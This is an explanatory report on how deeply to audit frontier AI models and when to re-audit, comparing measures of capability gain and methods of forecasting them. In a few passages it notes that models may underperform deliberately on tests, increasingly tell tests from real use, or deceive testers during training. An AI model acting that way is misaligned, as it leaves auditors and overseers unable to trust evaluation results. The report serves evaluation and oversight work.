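# Matching the Depth of AI Audits to Expected Capability Gains, and When to Audit Again

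## Why audits differ in depth, and the terms needed

An audit of an AI model examines the model, its safeguards and the evidence its developer offers about both. Auditors usually want to find out whether the model could do serious harm, such as helping someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, and whether the safeguards would hold. Audits concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, because nobody has much experience yet with what the newest ones can do.

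Developers now release new versions every few weeks, and a deep audit can take just as long. Auditors, developers and regulators therefore have to ration their effort by deciding how thoroughly to examine a new model before release, and which later changes to an audited model call for another audit. Both decisions naturally depend on how much more capable the model has become or will become. Much of the difficulty is in predicting that gain.

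### How a frontier model is made

A model is a neural network, a web of connected processing units. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides this work into stages. The stages often overlap, and different companies sometimes carry them out.

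Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound through the network, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with a broad stock of information but no particular application. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation.

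Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, such as a collection of X-ray images. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the ones it does not. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a check that the answer is correct. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so the model keeps changing over the course of testing.

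Users rarely interact with a model alone. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Developers also write software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on a computer, which can add considerable ability without changing the model's weights. The developer may keep the system for internal use, offer it through an app or a programming interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A model's deployment conditions are its tools, its users, the limits on its use, the access to fine-tuning and the openness of its weights. A developer can tighten most of these conditions later, but it cannot recall published weights.

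Developers continue to fine-tune the model after release, which keeps it current and lets its abilities accumulate without repeating the pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pre-training, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. An auditor who watched only for large new pre-training runs would miss a growing share of the improvements.

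### Evaluations, audits and who carries them out

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Examples include multiple-choice questions in biology, a simulated network for the model to break into, and a trial in which novices attempt a laboratory task with and without the model's help. A test can understate a model's ability if the testers prompt the model badly or withhold tools that a real user would have. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the model's full ability through better prompting, tools or fine-tuning, and it has no natural stopping point. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes that testers can never guarantee they have found everything. It adds that trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability gradually becomes training the model to have it.

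An audit is broader than an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures a system's properties, from verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as a developer's figure for training compute. An audit draws on both and can examine a company's records, security and decision-making as well as its models. The paper reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for work by third parties with deep access to confidential information. The word "audit" is also used more loosely to include examinations by a developer's own staff, and how far an outsider should trust the result depends heavily on whether the audit was internal or independent.

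Test results mean little without a standard to compare them with, so many developers have set capability thresholds, levels of ability above which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published safety policies and that nine of the policies contained such thresholds. The thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The policies typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

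Developers do most of this testing. Their staff know the model best and have the most access to it, but they work for a company that also wants to release it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Independent evaluators have less of this conflict, though they depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. At the end of 2025, most of them had only the access of an ordinary user. Government bodies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed, which is fair evidence that external testing can add to internal testing.

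### Why every version cannot get the same audit

On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released Gemini 4 Neon. It was the laboratory's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and ranks them on a single index. Google had already been releasing models quickly in Flash, its faster and cheaper line, as Fortune reported in early September in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

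The steps between these models were very unequal. At the end of September, Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points above Google's previous non-Flash model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon followed four weeks later and took first place on a new version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Neon then beat Carbon by one point. On capability alone, it looks as if Argon needed a thorough audit and a much lighter one would have been enough for Neon.

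Neon was the smallest step in ability but had the widest initial release. It was open to the public from its first day, while Argon and Carbon both went first to selected users. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon also replaced Argon in the Gemini app. An auditor who looked only at the index would have missed how widely Neon was released.

This pace can be compared with the estimates of testing time in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Mostly automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Closer testing of a model that may be near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings look worrying. The most realistic exercises, which simulate large parts of an attack from start to finish, are so demanding that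 the Forum doubts they are feasible, or even informative, for every model.

Four releases in 49 days leave about sixteen days between releases. A team that spent two weeks closely testing each model in turn would have almost no break, and no time to run a simulation or deal with an unexpected problem. A rich developer can hire more people and test models in parallel. Outside organizations have less slack because they may serve several developers at once. For example, Artificial Analysis published its results for two new OpenAI models the day before Neon came out.

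Money and specialist labour are the tighter limits. Anthropic observed in 2024 that question-and-answer tests are quick to build and run but are a poor measure of real danger. Human trials need careful baselines and enough participants to give a meaningful result. Realistic computer environments take a lot of engineering, and if a task uses the open internet, people must review what the model does. Automation will make some of this work cheaper. But as long as expert time is scarce, requiring the same depth for every version would probably make all the audits shallow.

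### The case for proportion, and its main risk

Proportion means starting with light screening, a quick and mostly automated check, and using the results to decide which models go on to a full audit, the deepest examination that a given scheme provides for. The case for this rests on evidence as well as cost. If a full audit finds that a model falls well short of every capability threshold, that model can serve as the reference model for later versions. A new version that is only slightly more able very likely falls short too, and comparing scores may be enough to show it. This inference fails after a large jump in capability, because the new version may have abilities that the earlier auditors had no reason to look for. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly holds that small improvements often need less intensive assessment, while large, rapid ones warrant earlier and more thorough testing.

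The inference also depends on the margin, which is how far the model is below a threshold. An extra point that matters little in a model far below the threshold could be decisive in one just under it, so the size of the expected gain cannot by itself determine how deep an audit should be.

Critics of matching audit depth to expected gains worry, or should, that someone has to judge a gain small before the evidence is in, and that this judgment determines how much evidence anyone collects. Expecting too small a gain is by far the more serious mistake, because a dangerous model may then reach the public after a check too light to reveal the error. A developer that expects too large a gain loses some weeks and some money.

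Such a mistake is easy to make. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that nobody can yet reliably predict how a given rise in benchmark scores will translate into real-world ability. A new kind of skill, such as operating a computer, may change the risks even if the model does worse on traditional tests. A low score may reflect refusals, poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance. Deliberate underperformance has become harder to dismiss, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

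If testers compare each version only with the one before it, ten modest gains can add up to a very large one without triggering a full audit. Testers can avoid this by comparing every version with the reference model, which is the last version that had a full audit.

Auditing every model to the same depth would still take effort away from the models that most need it, but these objections do suggest treating the first estimate as provisional. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers already track a few indicators during training, and an unexpected jump can prompt immediate investigation and fuller testing. An unexpectedly low score can do the same, because it may mean that the test is faulty or that the model performed below its ability.

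### Two decisions and four changes

How deeply to audit a model before release and when to audit it again are separate decisions that rest on different evidence. The first is partly a forecast, often about a model still in training. The second concerns a model that people have already examined and a change that someone, possibly a customer or another company, can usually describe. The second decision calls for a re-audit trigger, which is a condition that requires a new audit once it is met.

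In May 2024, Anthropic's practice was to test a new model once its compute reached four times that of the last model tested, and to retest its most capable model every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning. Retesting was needed because audits become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when a key assumption fails. When they surveyed practice at the end of 2025, companies frequently updated their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess them.

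An invented example illustrates both decisions. A developer trained Model M with 3×10^26 FLOP, and M had a full audit in January. Four changes then come up, each considered separately with M as the reference model. The size of Change A is given in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms so that models with equal amounts have the same expected performance.

| Change (invented) | Who makes it | What happens | Size |
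|---|---|---|---|
| A | M's developer | A new pre-training run | 6 times M's effective compute |
| B | M's developer | Reinforcement learning on M, after which success on a set of cyber tasks rises from 20% to 60% | 5% of M's training compute, or 1.5×10^25 FLOP |
| C | Another company | Fine-tuning of M on legal documents | 0.1% of M's training compute, or 3×10^23 FLOP |
| D | M's developer | New tools for M, and fine-tuning opened to customers | No change to the weights |

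Change A uses by far the most compute, but compute is only a guide to what the new model will be able to do. Change B uses a twentieth of the compute of the original training and triples the success rate in a field where many developers have set thresholds. Change C involves very little training, on a subject that sounds harmless, but the company doing it may never have seen the January audit. Change D leaves the weights unchanged, but it lets the model act through tools the auditors did not test and lets customers train their own versions.

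## Measuring how much more capable a model has become

An auditor needs a common unit to compare Change A with Change B, but no existing unit works well for both. Training compute measures what a developer puts into a model, while benchmark scores and task lengths measure what the model can do. Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain express better performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it.

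### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of these to calculate. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then multiply by six. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule to estimate that a model with 13 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, took about 8×10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, and it does not depend on the choice of test.

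Training compute is a reasonable proxy for ability because larger training runs have raised performance in a fairly regular way. But the relationship holds best among models built by the same methods, since a better training method produces a better model with the same number of operations. Training compute also doesn't measure gains from prompting and tools, so it would not reflect Change D.

### Effective compute

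Effective compute adjusts training compute to account for better algorithms. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a K-fold increase means that a pre-trained model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. The developer has to test the new model, then use the way the baseline's scores rise with compute to work out how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new score. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets from fields related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It made a fourfold increase in effective compute one of its triggers for a comprehensive assessment.

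A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a developer that uses 3 times as much compute and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for an effective increase of 9 times. The factors multiply because the developer runs 3 times as many operations and each one achieves 3 times as much. Twice that rate of progress would mean two such steps in the same period, or an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Change A's sixfold increase could likewise come from twice the compute and three times the efficiency, or from six times the compute with no gain in efficiency.

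Anthropic called how to measure capability gains an open research question and said that it might replace the metric. The result depends on which datasets the developer chooses and how it weights them, since a model can improve a lot at programming and very little at biology. Estimating the gain by multiplying the inputs may also give a different figure from testing the finished model.

A more serious problem for auditors is that the definition covers only pre-trained models. Anthropic had no metric for the accumulated effect of fine-tuning and better elicitation, so it measured that effect in months of calendar time. Six months of intense reinforcement learning would therefore have counted the same as six months of minor adjustments.

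### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain is an attempt to put post-training improvements on the same scale. Davidson and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute, with the improvement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach *p\**.
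4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

A result of 5 means the improvement raised performance as much as training with five times the compute would have. All the models should be compute-optimal, meaning their developers balanced model size and training data to get the most from the compute.

The third step usually requires an assumption about how scores rise with compute. The simplest is that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. In one of the paper's cases, 200 times as much compute raised a mathematics score by 20 points, while a better method of training the model that checked the answers raised it by 8. Under this assumption, the gain from the better method is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

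Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and instead used results from other papers, mostly on models from the period of GPT-3 and GPT-4. The figures are therefore dated, and many are only lower bounds. Most of the improvements they examined had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, though some methods made the model 100 times more expensive to run. The individual figures are uncertain, but it is hard to dismiss the general finding that a developer could get a large improvement from training that would barely add to a count of FLOP.

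The estimated gain from the same method could also vary widely between tests. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers had a gain of 5 on one set of mathematics problems and 1,700 on a harder set. Davidson and colleagues found some of these estimates implausibly high and suspected that their simple scaling assumption was wrong.

Change B shows how much the compute-equivalent gain depends on that assumption. Reinforcement learning raised Model M's success on cyber tasks by 40 percentage points. If ten times the pre-training compute would have added 20 points, the gain is 10^(40/20), or 100. If it would have added only 5 points, the gain is 10^(40/5), or 100 million. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, and the larger figure mainly reflects how little extra pre-training would have helped.

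For some improvements, the gain cannot be meaningfully calculated. A model without web access cannot browse the web however long its developer trains it, so no amount of compute can serve as *C′*. Compute-equivalent gain is probably most useful as a rough warning that a change that takes little compute may still have a large effect, but a regulator would have trouble defending it as a precise trigger.

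### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, measures capability from results on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and leaves out compute. According to its *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum and their scores no longer show which is more capable. Two models released a few years apart may therefore have no informative benchmark in common.

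The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking benchmarks through models that have been tested on several of them. The method comes from educational testing, where pupils may sit exams of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, and the index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its safety researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

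As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a statistical model estimates three quantities together: each AI model's capability *C*, each benchmark's difficulty *D*, and each benchmark's slope *α*, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. They are related by

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. Epoch AI fixes the capability scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Differences between capability values are therefore informative, but single values and ratios are not. For example, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

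*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain is a little over four months of progress. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 169 and a slope of 0.21, the formula gives an increase in expected score from 50% to 74%.

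Epoch AI had also just changed its statistical method so that it could estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues estimated a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. An auditor could use such a probability when comparing a new version with its reference model, since a small difference in scores may be noise.

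The index has its own weaknesses. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. Scores can also shift as new results come in, even for a model that nobody has retested. Anyone who sets a re-audit trigger in ECI points would therefore have to specify which edition of the index applies.

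### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, time. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A curve fitted to the results relates a model's chance of success to the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a twelve-hour horizon does not necessarily work for twelve hours, and it may fail at much shorter tasks of another kind.

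As models have improved, the task set has become less able to measure them precisely. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, then reached about twelve hours. But its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the task set had few very long tasks and the model was close to exhausting it. That range is compatible with anything from almost no improvement over Opus 4.5 to a thirteenfold one.

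METR updated its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026, describing capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

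*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measure is therefore better for judging how fast models are improving than how far one model is below a fixed threshold.

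The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

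### Where a single number misleads

The four changes to Model M would look very different on these measures.

| Change (invented) | Training compute | Effective compute | Compute-equivalent gain | ECI and time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new pre-training run | Depends on how much of the gain comes from algorithms | 6 times | Does not apply | Probably a clear rise |
| B: reinforcement learning, with large cyber gains | 1.05 times | No change under Anthropic's 2025 definition | Large, but very uncertain | Perhaps little, if the gain stays within cyber tasks |
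| C: another company's fine-tuning on legal documents | 1.001 times | No change under the same definition | Unknown without tests | Perhaps little |
| D: new tools and customer fine-tuning | No change | No change | No meaningful value for tasks that require the tools | No change until someone tests the model with the tools |

Change B should worry an auditor most, because a general index can miss a gain in one dangerous field. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI that now adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks. The Cyber ECI can reveal a sudden jump, but auditors can't use domain scores to compare long-term progress between fields, because Epoch AI scales every domain score to the pace of the general index.

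An early version of the cyber index helped settle a dispute about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

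Two things had hidden the gap. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before its development was complete, and that copy was close to GPT-5.5. An audit that named only "Mythos Preview" would have left it unclear which version the findings described. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which compresses the differences between high scores. Epoch AI lists the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so by the ECI formula a model at 169 should score 99.3% and a model at 174 should score 99.8%. The same five-point gain in ECI would add 24 percentage points on a hard test.

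Even a good cyber index covers only part of cyber risk. Most of the benchmarks measured whether a model could exploit a known software vulnerability. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code, so it relied on indirect evidence. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, so more searching may explain much of the rise. On curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The evidence for a large gain in exploitation is strong, but the size of any gain in discovery remains unclear.

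Old tests can also overstate what a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Newsroom America reports that METR's update included a similar check, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The gap between test results and real work may exist partly because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and most benchmarks use such questions.

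Several separate scores preserve some of the information that a single index loses. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skill scores because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on expert science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single ranking can represent both patterns. An audit would need a score covering each field that has a capability threshold, as well as some tasks that the reference model consistently failed. METR's evaluation-design task is a good candidate for such a task. If a later model produced a useful design, it would show a new ability that could easily appear as only a small rise in a general index.

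## Forecasting the gain before and during a training run

Most measures of capability need a model to test. By the time one exists, it may be too late to hire specialists, build harder tests or secure the computers the model runs on. Developers therefore try to forecast the capability gain before a training run begins and correct the forecast during the run.

### Screening planned runs

A large developer may have many groups training models at once, and most of those models don't concern an auditor. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers start with a compute floor. They skip the assessment for runs that will use fewer FLOP than the floor, unless the model is specialised in a way that calls for a closer look, such as by training mostly on biological sequences.

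Above the floor, researchers and testers look together for signs of a large jump in capability. They consider whether the company plans a major launch in its most capable product series, which modalities the model will handle (text, images, sound and so on), how much compute it will need, and whether its architecture or algorithms have improved significantly. Developers call such improvements "compute multipliers" because they raise effective compute. The product series is only a commercial label, but it is a fair clue to where a company has put its best methods.

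This screening should cover post-training runs as well as pre-training runs. Change B, the reinforcement learning that tripled Model M's success on cyber tasks, used 5% of M's training compute and could easily fall below a compute threshold set for new models.

Models that developers expect to stay well below the frontier on broad tests usually need no further assessment. The others go on to testing, including any whose training plans might still change. If a team expects a model to go far beyond the current frontier, it may work out in advance how the new abilities could cause harm, and recommend closer monitoring during training or changes to the training data.

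How early a model has to be tested depends on the danger. Misuse by people with few resources mostly requires a wide release, so tests for it can wait until shortly before launch. But a model could do harm while still in training if it can act on its own or deceive its testers, or if a sophisticated attacker steals its weights.

### From compute to loss

Developers can forecast one result of pre-training well. A model in pre-training repeatedly guesses the next token in a text, and its loss measures how poor the guesses are. Loss falls so regularly as compute rises that a simple formula, called a scaling law, describes the curve:

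loss = E + k × C^(−b)

Here *C* is training compute, and *E* is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The developer trains a series of small models, finds the values of *E*, *k* and *b* that best fit their losses, and extends the curve to the planned run. If *b* were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above *E*, and a hundred times would remove about 21%.

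The forecast holds only for models trained in the same way. Developers often choose to train a smaller model on more data than is most efficient, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by converting each model's compute into the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss.

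Loss is a poor guide to dangerous abilities, partly because it is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that passages about exploiting software make up 0.01% of the test text and are about as hard to predict as the rest. A model could halve its loss on those passages while its overall loss fell by only 0.005%. Measuring loss separately on technical texts helps, but predicting a text about hacking is still a different task from breaking into a network. Pre-training loss also doesn't reflect abilities the model later gains from reinforcement learning and tools.

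In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game" (quoted in Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *Declare and Justify*). Forecasting has improved since then, but mostly for benchmark scores.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities are almost absent in smaller models and strong in larger ones, even though loss falls smoothly as models grow. Researchers call these abilities "emergent" and disagree about whether the jumps are real. If they are, a developer could extrapolate every curve correctly and still miss a dangerous ability.

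Sceptics attribute many of the jumps to strict scoring. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, gives the example of a test that accepts only an exact answer and gives no credit for correct steps. If a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right, a model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time completes the task in 0.6% of attempts. At 80% per step it completes the task in 11% of attempts, and at 95% in 60%. Gradual improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in success on the whole task.

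Partial credit is worth recording because it shows progress that a count of completed attempts misses. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps but would have scored zero if only completed attempts counted.

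Even when partial credit shows success at each step rising gradually, the danger can rise suddenly, because an attacker usually needs the whole chain to work. Testers also have to know the steps in advance, and a capable model may find a route they did not think of. Auditors therefore still have to prepare for jumps, though the sceptics are probably right about many of the graphs.

### Forecasting from other models' scores

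Another approach, observational scaling laws, uses patterns in the scores of many published models, so there is no need to train a new series. It reduces a table of models and benchmarks to a few underlying measures of ability. Pimpale and colleagues report that earlier work found the first of these, PC-1, accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores. A forecaster can then relate PC-1 to compute within one family of models, and relate individual benchmarks to PC-1. However, the method cannot place a new family until that family has several benchmark results.

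Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best models' scores. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The other four used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, either PC-1 or an Elo rating, and then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. Elo ratings come from people choosing between two models' answers.

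They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to older models and predicting newer ones. The typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points) were:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An error of 8 points is respectable, but it gives an auditor little reassurance. Release date works as a predictor because it is a proxy for everything that improves over time, including algorithms and compute. It forecasts the score of the best model in the world on a given date. But a developer needs to know how its own next model will perform, and this method gives the same forecast for any two models released in the same week.

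The paper then forecast how well agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) would perform in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it predicted 54% with a simple set-up and 87% with the best available elicitation. These forecasts differ so much because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' own simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. The method did not account for extra computation at the time of use, which the researchers warned might make the forecasts too low.

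### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Pre-training has had usable scaling laws for years, but reinforcement learning had nothing comparable when Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed an S-shaped curve for it:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

*R* is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute *C*. *R₀* is the share it solved at the start, and *A* is the ceiling *R* approaches. *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

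In the main experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour) and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the extended curve closely. When they fitted the curve to 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model's training and extended it to 45,000, the result was similar.

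The ceiling depended on the training method, and sometimes on small details. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling, *A*, from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that did better at small scale fell behind at large scale. A developer that changes its method between the pilot and the main run therefore needs a new forecast.

Predicting the result of doubling the compute is also an easy test of a forecast, at least if the model is already close to its ceiling, because different forecasting rules give similar answers. With invented values of *R₀* = 0.21, *A* = 0.61, *B* = 1 and *C_mid* = 10,000 GPU-hours, the S-curve has the model solving 50% of problems after 25,000 hours, 54% after 50,000 and 57% after 100,000. A forecaster who saw the first two results and assumed that every doubling adds the same number of points would predict 59% at 100,000 hours, only two points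 higher. At 400,000 hours, the S-curve gives 60% and the simpler rule gives 69%.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared these two kinds of curve and found that both fitted the existing data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. The curves' forecasts were highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute used for fitting, but varied more on coding and planning. Hacking is more like coding and planning than mathematics. Developers also increase compute by much more than a factor of two. Khatri and colleagues note that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. These methods can help a developer manage a run from day to day, but their forecasts are weak evidence about a run ten times larger than the last.

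### How forecasts have fared

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

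Forecasts for 2025 alone came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was about right on several benchmarks. The clear exception was Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Survey median | 40% in 2025 | 40.7% |
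| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | Survey median | 60% in 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | Survey median | 62% in 2025 | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |

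The largest forecasting error was in mathematics research. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. Todd also did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters can correct both mistakes, and Todd reports doing better after the end of 2025. The set of forecasts is small, and some were right, such as the forecast that AI would not yet have large effects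 on GDP and employment. Still, most of the errors on capability were underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind.

Forecasters were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them could be right.

The UK institute had a similar surprise with its own tests. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the institute built harder simulated networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network that has passed a security review, and the test's builders planted no route in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer" than it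 did, Shanklin reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

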